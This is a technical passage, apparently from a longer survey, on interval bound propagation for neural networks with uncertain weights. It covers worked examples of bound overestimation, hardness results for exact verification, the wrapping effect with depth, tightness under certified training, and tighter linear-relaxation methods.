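The expression in brackets has its smallest value, (1 − ε)² − (1 + ε)² = −4ε, when w_p and v_p are 1 − ε and w_q and v_q are 1 + ε. Because this value is negative, the margin is smallest when a is largest, at 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1 the smallest margin is 0.5 − 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.06, and by the same argument the largest is 0.94.

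| Calculation | Lowest margin | At ε = 0.1 | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.5 − 4ε − 4ε² | 0.06 | about 0.112 |
| Endpoint product | 0.5 − 6ε − 2ε³ | −0.102 | about 0.083 |
| Midpoint-radius product | 2.5 − 2(1 + ε)³ | −0.162 | about 0.077 |

The true tolerance is about 0.112. IBP with endpoint products certifies 74% of it, and the midpoint-radius version 69%.

The terms in ε explain most of the difference. A small increase in the weight that produces a raises p and q equally, so it leaves the margin unchanged when the other weights have their trained values. To first order, only the four later weights contribute to the true minimum, which gives 4ε. IBP also counts the first weight twice, once through p and once through q, which gives 6ε. The full gap between the true minimum and the endpoint bound is 2ε(1 − ε)², the width of a's interval times the smallest product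 of the later weights on the path through p, because the bound uses a = 1 − ε on that path while the true minimum uses a = 1 + ε.

The ReLUs do not cause this overestimate, because every pre-activation in the example stays positive. With exact weights and a varying input, a network whose ReLUs do not switch on or off is a linear function plus a constant, so multiplying its weight matrices together first gives the exact output range. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that only about 1% of neurons can switch for the networks and input changes usually studied. With uncertain weights, the output is still a polynomial after the ReLU states are fixed, and a weight from an early layer appears in many of its terms. Factoring out *a* removes the repetition in the worked example, but larger networks have too many overlapping paths for this to work in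 general.

### Checking whether a bound is exact

Tracing a bound backwards through the network can show that it is exact. The calculation of an output's lower bound uses one end of each activation interval in the last hidden layer. Each of those ends was computed from ends of the intervals in the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. If the trace uses only one end of each neuron's interval, a single choice of weights gives all these values at once, and the network with those weights reaches the bound. If the trace uses both ends of some neuron's interval, as it does for neuron a in the worked example, the bound is usually too low.

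By this check, the output ranges are exact at any depth if every weight interval after the first layer is non-negative, because each upper bound then uses only upper ends and each lower bound uses only lower ends. In such networks, raising a hidden activation can never lower an output. A margin between two classes rarely has this form, because subtracting one output from another introduces negative weights.

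In ordinary networks, conflicts are almost certain because the weights have both signs. As a rough estimate, suppose that a first-layer neuron feeds n neurons in the second hidden layer, and that each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. All n paths then use the same end of the first-layer neuron's interval with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 512 for n = 10.

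Even in a small network, most of an interval's width can be overestimation. Szász and Bánhelyi varied the inputs and compared plain interval arithmetic with a method that stores each neuron as a formula in the earlier variables. On a network with three layers of 50 neurons and input intervals 0.02 wide, the average output width was 4.70 with plain intervals and 0.62 with formulas. Both methods are sound, so the true average width is at most 0.62, and at least 87% of the plain interval width was overestimation.

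### An input that also varies

If the input varies as well as the weights, interval bounds can lose the dependence between neurons even with one hidden layer. Suppose an input x between 0.9 and 1.1 feeds two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, through separate weights that also lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output weights are fixed, and the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3.

With x fixed at 1, the lowest margin is 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.1, which IBP finds exactly. With x uncertain, the two weights can still differ by at most 0.2, and x multiplies that difference, so the lowest true margin is 0.3 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. IBP instead combines h₁ = 0.81 with h₂ = 1.21 and returns −0.1. The uncertain input has the same effect as the shared activation a in the worked example. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) likewise explains that interval bounds are not generally the tightest because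 they ignore dependencies between a layer's inputs.

### Weights that appear in several places

The exactness proof for one hidden layer also relies on each neuron having its own weights. A convolutional layer does not meet this condition because it applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in an image.

The simplest case is a filter with one weight w between 0.9 and 1.1, applied to two pixels that both have the value 1. The two activations, h₁ and h₂, both equal w, so a margin of h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 is 0.1 for every value of w. IBP gives each activation the interval [0.9, 1.1] and bounds the margin by [−0.1, 0.3]. Because the lower bound is negative, certification fails even though the weight has no effect on the margin.

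In practice, a layer can have far more neurons than weights. The first layer of one convolutional network in Zubair and colleagues' experiments has 72 weights and 6,272 neurons. If the biases are exact, its possible pre-activations vary in at most 72 independent directions, whereas with intervals all 6,272 neurons can vary separately.

Zubair and colleagues tracked each weight's effect on all neurons together in the first two convolutional layers. This would have taken too much memory for the next three layers, so there they replaced the exact set of pre-activations with a box. They measured weight changes as a percentage of the range of the layer's weights. The largest change at which they could certify all 20 images they tested was 0.5% for the first layer and 0.2% for the second, but only about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03% for the next three. They attribute the sudden drop mainly to the boxes.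 However, the later layers also have more weights (4,608 in the third, compared with 1,152 in the second), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

A scale factor is an extreme case of a shared parameter. Quantised networks often store weights as integers and multiply a whole group of them by one scale. Suppose two outputs are 3s and 2s, where the scale s lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The margin between them is 3s − 2s = s, so it is at least 0.7. Computing a separate interval for each output gives [2.1, 3.9] and [1.4, 2.6], and subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. Umuroglu, Berganski and colleagues (2025) require scales and biases to be constants in *SIRA*, a method that uses interval arithmetic to choose number formats for neural network hardware. They explain that allowing ranges for these values would complicate the analysis and produce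 very wide intervals.

### Outputs compared separately

The outputs all depend on the same last hidden layer, and computing a separate interval for each output also ignores this dependence. When the property compares only two classes, subtracting one class's row of output weights from the other's before computing the bounds removes this source of overestimation. Some properties involve several margins (differences between two outputs) at once, and exact bounds on each margin may not be enough to verify them.

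For example, an image classifier may count as correct if it predicts either of two similar dog breeds. Suppose that the outputs for the breeds are h and 2 − h, where the hidden activation h lies between 0 and 2, and that the output for "cat" is always 0.5. The larger of the two breed outputs is at least 1, so the network never predicts "cat". But each breed's margin over "cat" has the exact range [−0.5, 1.5]. These two intervals alone don't rule out both margins being negative in the same network, so a proof has to use the fact that one margin rises when the other falls.

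### Data sets and different worst networks

Certifying accuracy on a data set one example at a time loses dependence in another way. All examples pass through the same network, but each certificate is based on the worst network for its own example, and that network can differ between examples.

Suppose that one uncertain bias c lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and that two examples have margins of 0.05 + c and 0.05 − c. The network misclassifies the first example when c < −0.05 and the second when c > 0.05, so neither example gets a certificate and the certified accuracy is 0%. But no value of c makes the network misclassify both, so the true accuracy never falls below 50%.

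The gap between the true worst-case accuracy and the bound from per-example certificates can be almost 100 percentage points. Suppose we divide the range of one uncertain parameter into 100 equal parts, and each of 100 examples is misclassified only when the parameter lies in its own part. Each network then makes at most one mistake, so the worst accuracy is 99%, but per-example certificates give 0% because every example is misclassified for some value of the parameter.

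Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, study how far a network's weights may move before its performance on an earlier task falls below a set standard. For N examples, the quantity they limit is the largest average loss that any single network in the permitted set can have:

max over networks of (loss₁ + … + loss_N)/N.

Bounding each example separately gives an upper limit on a different quantity, in which the maximum comes before the average:

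(max loss₁ + … + max loss_N)/N.

The second expression is never smaller than the first, so the bound is sound. The two are equal only if one network is the worst for every example. Otherwise, a gap remains even when the bound on each example is exact, and closing it requires a calculation that keeps track of the weights across examples.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Uncertain first-layer weights can represent a varying input, as described earlier, if radii may differ between weights. Biases can do the same with a single radius per layer. The construction adds a first layer with one neuron for each input value, and each neuron's bias varies over the interval of the value it replaces. The new network's input is zero, so the added weights have no effect, and all later parameters are exact. The ReLU leaves non-negative values, such as pixel values, unchanged. If some values are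 negative, adding a constant makes them non-negative, and the next layer's biases can cancel it.

The new network can then produce exactly the outputs that the original network produces over the input box. If every input value may change by the same amount, the construction needs only one nonzero radius, for the first layer's biases. Exact verification with layer-wise radii is therefore at least as hard as exact input verification.

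The construction adds one hidden layer, so an input problem with one hidden layer becomes a weight problem with two. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that the input problem is already co-NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, that is, at least as hard as the co-NP-complete problems described earlier. The problem for weight boxes is therefore co-NP-hard with two hidden layers, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case, whereas a few matrix multiplications give the exact answer with one hidden layer.

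A network built from a graph shows where the difficulty comes from. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a version in which each point i of the graph corresponds to an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. For each line between two points i and j, the network has two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). Their sum is the distance |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the network outputs the total of these distances over all the lines.

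If all values but one are fixed, this sum is a convex function of the remaining value, so it reaches its maximum when that value is 0 or 1. Repeating this for each value shows that some assignment of zeros and ones gives the largest output. For any assignment of zeros and ones, the output is the number of lines that connect a zero to a one. Finding the largest such number is the Max-Cut problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly on every graph.

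For a triangle, the largest count is 2, because two of the three points must have the same value. IBP bounds each of the six hidden neurons by [0, 1], so its upper bound is 6. The two neurons for a line are never positive together, and taking this into account lowers the bound to 3. Lowering it to 2 requires reasoning about all three lines at once. In larger graphs, such constraints interact, and resolving them can take very long.

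The problem remains hard even when the intervals are small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella's result holds for every set of inputs that contains an open region, however small. Their network also sums distances but gives each a positive or negative weight. Shrinking all its inputs by some factor shrinks the output by the same factor, which doesn't change whether the output can be positive. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a ReLU network's largest output within any fixed factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee bounds within, say, ten times the true value for every network.

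Exact verification can also be hard when only a few parameters are uncertain. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the input problem is co-NP-complete for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1. By the construction with biases, exact verification is therefore hard for deep networks with even a single uncertain bias.

These results also hold when the later weights can vary slightly. Soltanalian builds hard networks from logical formulas with m clauses. The largest output is either at least m/60 above a threshold or at least m/60 below it, and deciding which is NP-hard. Soltanalian also shows that changing every weight and bias by at most ε shifts the output by at most 23mε. For any ε below 1/1380, or about 0.0007, this shift is smaller than m/60, so the largest output stays on the same side of the threshold across the whole weight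 box. The problem therefore remains hard when all later parameters have such a radius, provided that missing connections stay missing. The first-layer biases can have the same radius if the weights that follow them are larger in proportion.

Soltanalian's theorem concerns networks whose weights have random noise added before verification. Even with this noise, no exact verifier has a short expected running time for every starting network, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. Most trained networks may still be easier to verify than the ones constructed for the proof.

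If every weight appears only once, the exact problem is no harder than solving a mixed-integer linear program. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal showed how to remove the uncertain weights from the problem. For fixed, non-negative incoming activations, a neuron's pre-activation can take any value between the sum computed with the lower weight endpoints and the sum computed with the upper ones. Both sums are linear in the activations, so adding one binary variable per neuron to describe the ReLU gives a mixed-integer linear program that represents each layer exactly.

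This encoding answers a question that Wurm left open. If some network in the weight box makes a mistake, the values of the yes-or-no variables are enough to confirm it quickly, because a linear program can find the remaining values. Verification is therefore in co-NP and, given the hardness result, co-NP-complete for fully connected ReLU networks without shared weights. Wurm's stronger hardness result applies to networks with shared weights, where the encoding fails because choosing a weight for one neuron also fixes a weight for another.

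An exact encoding can still take too long to solve. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal applied theirs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The solver Gurobi did not return an answer for the full network. They obtained output ranges only after merging neurons to produce a much smaller network with interval weights.

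## How fast the bounds widen with depth and layer width

The exact range of an output is hard to compute, but a simple recursion describes how its interval bounds grow. The recursion tracks the radius of each interval, which is half the interval's width. Each layer multiplies the uncertainty from earlier layers and adds uncertainty from its own weights.

### The radius recursion

Let rₖ be the vector of radii of layer k's activation intervals, and uₖ the vector of their upper ends. The midpoint-radius product gives each pre-activation a radius of |W|r + ε(‖m‖₁ + ‖r‖₁) + ε_b, where m and r are the midpoints and radii of the incoming activations. These activations are non-negative and m + r = u, so the two norms add up to ‖u‖₁. The endpoint product never gives a wider interval, and the ReLU never widens one. Therefore

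rₖ ≤ |Wₖ| rₖ₋₁ + ε‖uₖ₋₁‖₁ + ε_b,

where the last two terms apply to every neuron in the layer. In the first layer, r₀ is zero and ‖x‖₁ takes the place of ‖u₀‖₁.

Layer k's own weights and biases add uncertainty sₖ = ε‖uₖ₋₁‖₁ + ε_b. This amount is the same for every neuron in the layer and grows with the size of the incoming activations.

The term |Wₖ| rₖ₋₁ is the uncertainty carried over from the previous layer, multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. Changes that reach a neuron through weights of opposite sign may cancel, but the recursion always adds their magnitudes because it ignores the dependence between the previous layer's outputs.

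Uncertain weights also amplify old uncertainty slightly more than exact weights do. Since u = m + r, the fresh term includes ε‖r‖₁, so the midpoint-radius product in effect multiplies each old radius by |w| + ε instead of |w|. For a neuron with 256 inputs and ε = 0.01, this raises the sum of the multipliers by 2.56.

Substituting the recursion into itself gives the output radius. For three layers of weights,

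r₃ ≤ s₃ + |W₃| s₂ + |W₃||W₂| s₁,

where each s now stands for a vector with identical entries. In a deeper network, the absolute weight matrices of all later layers likewise multiply each layer's fresh uncertainty.

In the worked example with neurons a, p and q and ε = 0.1, the fresh amounts are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.242. The first two each reach the margin along two paths with weights of size 1, so they contribute 0.2 and 0.22. The sum 0.2 + 0.22 + 0.242 = 0.662 is the radius of the midpoint-radius interval [−0.162, 1.162], while the true radius is 0.44. Most of the difference comes from the first layer's 0.2, which almost cancels in the true margin.

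Removing connections makes the bounds widen more slowly. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) shows, for exact weights and varying inputs, that removing a nonzero weight makes an output interval strictly narrower if the activation entering through that weight is uncertain and an intact path leads from the neuron to the output without passing through a ReLU that is always off or has an interval of zero width. In a weight box, the removed connection should also stay at exactly zero, because if it may still vary by ε, it can add as much as εu to the neuron's radius.

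### An estimate for random weights

If all incoming activations have the same radius, a neuron multiplies that radius by the sum of its absolute weights. This sum is easy to estimate for a network before training. ReLU networks commonly start with normally distributed weights that have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. The average absolute value of such a weight is 2/√(πn), so the sum over n weights averages

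2√(n/π).

For n = 256, this factor is about 18. If half of the incoming neurons are off in every network in the weight box, they contribute nothing and the factor falls to about 9. The factor is also about 9 if the pre-activation intervals are centred near zero, because the ReLU then halves their widths. Making the layers four times as wide doubles the factor.

The true effect of a change grows much more slowly than the bounds. It depends on the product of the signed weight matrices, and each entry of that product is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. When the weights have variance 2/n and half of the neurons are off, the typical size of an entry doesn't change with the number of matrices multiplied.

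The table applies this rough estimate to a network with five layers of weights and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. It assumes that every layer adds the same fresh uncertainty s, and that ε is so small that no ReLU switches and products of two changes are negligible. The numbers are output radii in multiples of s.

| Layer whose weights vary | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (output) | 1 | 1 |
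| Fourth | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 81 | 9 |
| Second | 729 | 9 |
| First | 6,561 | 9 |
| All five | 7,381 | 37 |

The interval bounds are about 200 times too wide when all the weights vary. The first layer accounts for 89% of their width but only about a quarter of the true width, so its large share comes mostly from the method. For the layers to contribute equally to the interval bounds, the first layer's radius would have to be 6,561 times smaller than the last layer's.

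This widening matters when someone uses the bounds to decide how far each weight may move. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect their method to give early layers much narrower ranges than later ones, and warn that in deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen. They also blame loose interval bounds for the extreme learning rates, from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, in an earlier method, InterContiNet. Training changes the weights, so measured certified radii need not follow the estimate's ninefold steps.

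### The wrapping effect

Bounds can widen at every layer even when the true set of activations does not grow at all. Consider layers with two neurons and the exact weight matrix

H = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

with biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Suppose that the activations entering the first of these layers fill a square of radius s. Multiplying by H turns the square by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original, and IBP passes this whole box to the next layer, including corners that no network can reach.

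The next layer maps the true set back to the original square, because H times H is the identity matrix. But IBP applies H to the enlarged box and encloses the result in a box √2 times as wide. After ten layers, the interval box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as at the start, while the true set is back to its starting size. The overestimates multiply even though each step computes the smallest possible box for its input box.

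If the weights of all these layers vary too, the unrolled recursion gives the totals. Suppose the layer before the ten also has uncertain weights, and each of the eleven layers adds the same small amount s. To first order in ε, the interval radius is then about 107s and the true radius about 13s. The ratio is about 8 instead of 32 because much of the uncertainty enters in the later layers and passes through only a few others.

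In interval arithmetic, this growth is called the wrapping effect. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also gives it as the reason IBP boxes become conservative with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, as H does. With n neurons per layer, each layer widens the interval box by a factor of about √(2n/π). The smallest box around the true set is wider than the input box by about that factor in total, however many layers there are. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after four layers the interval box is about 4,000 times as wide as the input box, while the smallest box is about 8 times as wide.

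Krukowski and colleagues also measured the effect in image classifiers with exact weights and varying inputs. They chose inputs near the boundary between two predicted classes and compared three output ranges: the IBP interval, the range found by running the network on 1,000 random inputs from the box, and an interval from affine arithmetic, which stores each neuron's value as a linear formula in shared variables. The outputs were probabilities, so an interval of width 1 carries no information.

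IBP intervals reached width 1 at moderate perturbations, while affine arithmetic still gave informative intervals at larger ones. On medium and large convolutional networks for handwritten digits, the affine intervals were close to the sampled ranges. The true range contains the sampled range and lies within the affine interval, so nearly all of IBP's extra width on these networks was overestimation. The gap between IBP and affine widths was smaller in networks trained with IBP bounds.

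The effect also appears when a model applies a layer repeatedly. State-space models read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update a state of fixed size, so the length of the text acts like depth. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step multiplies a two-number state by

0.6 [[1, 1], [−1, 1]]

and adds an input that is uncertain by ε. The matrix shrinks every state by a factor of about 0.85, so the state's length never exceeds about 4.7ε. The absolute weights in each row add up to 1.2, however, and the interval radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1). After 50 steps it is about 23,000ε.

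Xie and Alanwar found the same contrast in trained models. They define looseness as the drop in margin that IBP computes for a small perturbation, divided by the largest drop possible to first order. In two models whose states rotate, looseness averaged 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ even without extra text before the document. Ten other models multiply each state value only by a non-negative number, so there is no cancellation between steps that IBP would ignore. Their looseness was large but changed only by factors of 0.69 to 1.06 when the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

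Some of these models compute their multipliers from uncertain inputs, so the multipliers are also intervals. If a multiplier has midpoint a and radius α, and the current state has midpoint c and radius r, the next state has radius (a + α)r + α|c| plus the new input's radius. This is the midpoint-radius rule for an uncertain weight, with α in place of ε.

### The tightness ratio

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures overestimation by tightness, which is the true output width divided by the IBP width. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and a tightness near 0 means almost all of their width is overestimation.

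For exact weights, a varying input and no ReLUs, both widths have simple formulas. If every input value may change by ε, the output radii of a network with three layers of weights are

- |W₃W₂W₁| ε in truth, with the absolute value taken after multiplying the matrices
- |W₃||W₂||W₁| ε under IBP, with the absolute value taken before.

In both cases, ε stands for a vector whose entries all equal ε. For two layers of random normal weights with n hidden neurons between them, the ratio of the average radii is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes both radii by the same factor, so a smaller initial scale does not change their ratio.

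Adding ReLUs raises tightness by a factor that approaches √2 in wide layers, because about half of the neurons drop out of both sums. Simulations gave a factor of about 1.42 for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. In linear networks, tightness falls exponentially with depth. For L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, so a six-layer linear network with at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer has a tightness below 0.0002.

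These results are for input boxes, but a short derivation extends the ratio to weight boxes with small radii. We again assume that no ReLU switches on or off and that products of two changes are negligible. Varying layer k's weights and biases shifts each of its pre-activations by up to sₖ. These shifts are independent because no two neurons share a weight. Later layers therefore respond as they would to an input box of radius sₖ.

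The tightness for the whole weight box is therefore the average, over all layers, of the tightness of the part of the network after each layer, weighted by the output width that IBP attributes to that layer. This tightness is 1 for the last two layers, which agrees with the exactness result for one hidden layer. Early layers usually have the lowest tightness and the largest share of the width. In the five-layer estimate above, the average is 37/7,381, or about 0.005.

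The derivation does not cover larger radii, at which ReLUs switch on or off and products of several weight changes matter. It also does not cover convolutional layers, whose shared weights loosen the bounds further.

### Training for tight bounds

IBP is exact for every input box of a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, the nonzero products of the weights along the paths between them all have the same sign. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows that under this condition, if W₂W₁ is a d × d matrix and all its entries and all the weights are nonzero, only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² signs can be chosen freely.

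The corresponding condition for deeper networks also makes the bounds exact for small weight boxes, as long as no ReLU switches on or off. If a hidden neuron is connected to an input, all paths from that neuron to an output can be extended back to the input along the same connections. When the extended paths all have the same sign, the original paths do too, so the bounds lose no cancellation after that neuron.

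Training can move a network towards this condition. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss over a whole input box, and with IBP bounds this favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. The same work compared four training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

- PGD training uses images altered by a projected gradient descent attack and no interval bounds.
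- IBP-R adds a weak penalty based on interval bounds.
- SABR computes interval bounds for a small part of the allowed input box.
- IBP training computes them for the whole box.

The table gives results for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier much more precise than IBP proved the prediction correct. The accuracy figures for IBP-R come from earlier work.

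| Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | not reported | 0.001 |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |

IBP training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than PGD training did, but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy despite its low tightness, so a precise verifier does not need tight interval bounds. At the larger limit of 8/255, IBP training reached a tightness of 0.977 and an accuracy of 42.2%, and its certified accuracy of 31.0% was higher than IBP-R's 27.9%.

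Depth and width also have different effects after training. In networks with 3 to 13 layers trained with IBP, the accuracy that IBP could certify on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising this accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Initial tightness falls only with the square root of the width, so training has less tightness to recover than when layers are added.

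Xie and Alanwar report a similar effect of training in sequence models. Their normally trained models with non-negative multipliers had a looseness between 508 and 178,000, and certified training reduced it to between 1.65 and 2.01.

All these networks were trained for varying inputs, but their bounds should also be fairly tight for small weight boxes. If IBP gives every active neuron in some layer the same radius for some input box, comparing the sums of path products shows that the part of the network after that layer is at least as tight as the whole network. Real layers have unequal radii, so this result makes tight weight bounds likely but does not guarantee them. The tightness values measured for input boxes do not apply to weight boxes.

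### What training cannot remove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that some overestimation remains however a network is built or trained. Their example has one input and three data points, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so an ideal classifier would tolerate any change smaller than 1 at each point. Such classifiers exist, but IBP cannot certify the full tolerance at all three points for any ReLU network.

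For example, the function 1 − |x| is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, as required, and a ReLU network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −r and r, its true minimum is 1 − r, but IBP bounds each ReLU by [0, r] and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. IBP therefore certifies the middle point only for r below 0.5, although it certifies the outer points for every r below 1. Another network might do better at the middle point, but the theorem rules out a perfect result at all three points.

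For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger limit. Suppose the data points are 2 apart and alternate between the classes. IBP cannot certify a tolerance of α at every point if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

The three-point theorem is about one network at several inputs, but the step its proof relies on also applies to a weight box, which describes many networks at one input. Suppose that a single bias varies around its trained value, all other parameters are fixed, and the margin is positive until it reaches zero at the same distance on both sides. The margin is then the output of a ReLU network whose input is the bias. The proof shows that IBP's range for the margin already contains zero on some smaller interval of biases, so the certified radius is strictly smaller than the true tolerance. With one hidden layer,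 the margin cannot reach zero on both sides, because it only rises or only falls as the bias grows. If all the weights vary, the true tolerance also shrinks, and the theorem no longer determines how it compares with the certified radius.

Bounds can still be too wide even when a method tracks the relations between neurons within each layer. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies methods that enclose each layer's possible activations in a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the paper's example, two hidden activations, u₁ and u₂, can take the values (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). The output is |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains both (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0.

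A method that processes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0 here, even if it uses the smallest possible convex set. Mao and colleagues proved that this error can be arbitrarily large for other networks. Their result is for varying inputs, but varying first-layer biases can replace the inputs, so it also holds for weight boxes that allow a separate radius for each layer.

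## Tighter ways to bound the outputs, and what they cost

IBP passes on one interval per neuron, with no record of which weights caused the variation. In the worked example with neurons a, p and q, it therefore combined a low value of a with a high value of a. Tighter methods also pass on relations between neurons, such as linear formulas or constraints, which takes more computation.

### Two lines around a ReLU

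Linear formulas are easy to combine, but a ReLU is not linear. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU between two straight lines instead. For a pre-activation z between L and U, Weng and colleagues use these lines:

- If L ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and both lines are z itself.
- If U ≤ 0, the activation is always zero, and so are both lines.
- If L < 0 < U, the lower line is sz and the upper line is s(z − L), where the slope s is U/(U − L).

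In the last case, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin. For neuron A from the earlier example, whose pre-activation lies in [−0.2, 0.6], the slope is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 0.2), which are 0.15 apart.

### One uncertain layer

Weng and colleagues' theorem covers changes to the weights of a single layer, N. The activations entering that layer are constants, so its pre-activations depend linearly on its weights. Backward substitution extends this linear dependence to the outputs. A lower bound on an output takes four steps:

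1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden activations.
2. Replace each activation with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each pre-activation with its weighted sum of earlier activations, and add up the coefficients of each earlier neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pre-activations of layer N remain.

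Effects that reach the output along different paths can cancel in step 3. Suppose that in the worked example only the weight into a varies, by up to 0.1. Both p and q equal a, so the margin p − q + 0.5 becomes a − a + 0.5, which is exactly 0.5. IBP gives [0.3, 0.7] for the same margin.

The final formula has the form c · z_N + d, where c is a vector of coefficients and d a constant. If a is the vector of activations entering layer N, the lower bound on the output is

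c · (W_N a + b_N) + d − ε‖c‖₁‖a‖₁.

The last term is the largest possible effect of the weight changes. These changes can shift each pre-activation by at most ε‖a‖₁, and the coefficients in c scale the shifts. Weng and colleagues obtain this term from Hölder's inequality, which also covers limits in other norms. If the changes to each neuron's weights have a p-norm of at most ε, then ‖a‖_q replaces ‖a‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the Euclidean norm, p and q are both 2.

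For example, take the network with neurons A and B and an output of 0.5A − 0.3B + 0.2. Let the first-layer weights and biases vary by 0.1 as before, and keep the output weights and bias exact. Neuron B is always active, so the lower bound on the output is 0.375z_A − 0.3z_B + 0.2. At the trained pre-activations of 0.2 and 1.4, this expression equals −0.145. Each pre-activation can shift by 0.4, so its value can fall by 0.4 × (0.375 + 0.3) = 0.27, to −0.415.

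To draw the lines, the method needs an interval for every pre-activation between layer N and the output. It computes these intervals layer by layer, with a separate backward substitution for each neuron, and this accounts for most of its computation.

Weng and colleagues find the certified radius by bisection, the repeated halving described earlier. Twenty halvings narrow the search range by a factor of about a million. Testing each radius requires computing new intervals and lines, but every radius that passes is certified.

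Weng and colleagues bound the correct and the rival output separately. Starting step 1 from the difference between the two outputs' weight rows would let terms common to both outputs cancel, as in the tighter IBP test.

### Several uncertain layers

When the weights in a second layer are also uncertain, the output contains products of unknown weights, as in the first example with w and v, so it is no longer linear in them.

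If two layers vary, S and a later layer N, Weng and colleagues use linear relaxation up to the activations that enter layer N and fall back on interval bound propagation (IBP) from there to the output. From layer N on, the calculation keeps no relations between neurons, even in layers with exact weights. If S and N are adjacent, there is no linear step between them, and the whole calculation is IBP.

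*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) avoids this fallback by letting the coefficients be intervals. It extends CROWN, a linear-relaxation algorithm for varying inputs, to networks whose weights and biases are intervals. Each backward step multiplies the coefficient intervals by the weight intervals of the next layer down. Once the backward steps reach the input, interval arithmetic turns the final formula into bounds on the output.

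On the worked example with ε = 0.1, interval coefficients give the exact answer. All ReLUs are active, so the only calculation is the coefficient of a:

1. The output weights of p and q lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9].
2. Multiplying by the weights from a gives [0.81, 1.21] for the path through p and [−1.21, −0.81] for the path through q.
3. The sum of the two, which is the coefficient of a, lies in [−0.4, 0.4].
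4. Multiplying by a, which lies in [0.9, 1.1], gives [−0.44, 0.44].

Adding the constant 0.5 gives a margin of [0.06, 0.94], which is the true range. IBP gave [−0.102, 1.102]. Backward substitution is tighter because it combines the two paths before multiplying by a.

The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line to substitute for the neuron, so we can't choose a line this way when the coefficient's interval crosses zero. One sound option is to multiply that interval by the neuron's activation interval instead of substituting a line.

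### Where linear bounds are looser than IBP

Linear relaxation is often tighter than IBP, but not always. In the example with neurons A and B, it gives an output range of [−0.415, 0.2], while IBP gives [−0.34, 0.2], which is exact because there is only one hidden layer. Linear relaxation's lower bound is looser because A's lower line falls to −0.15 at z = −0.2, where the ReLU's output is 0. Multiplying this gap by the output weight of 0.5 gives the difference of 0.075 between the two lower bounds.

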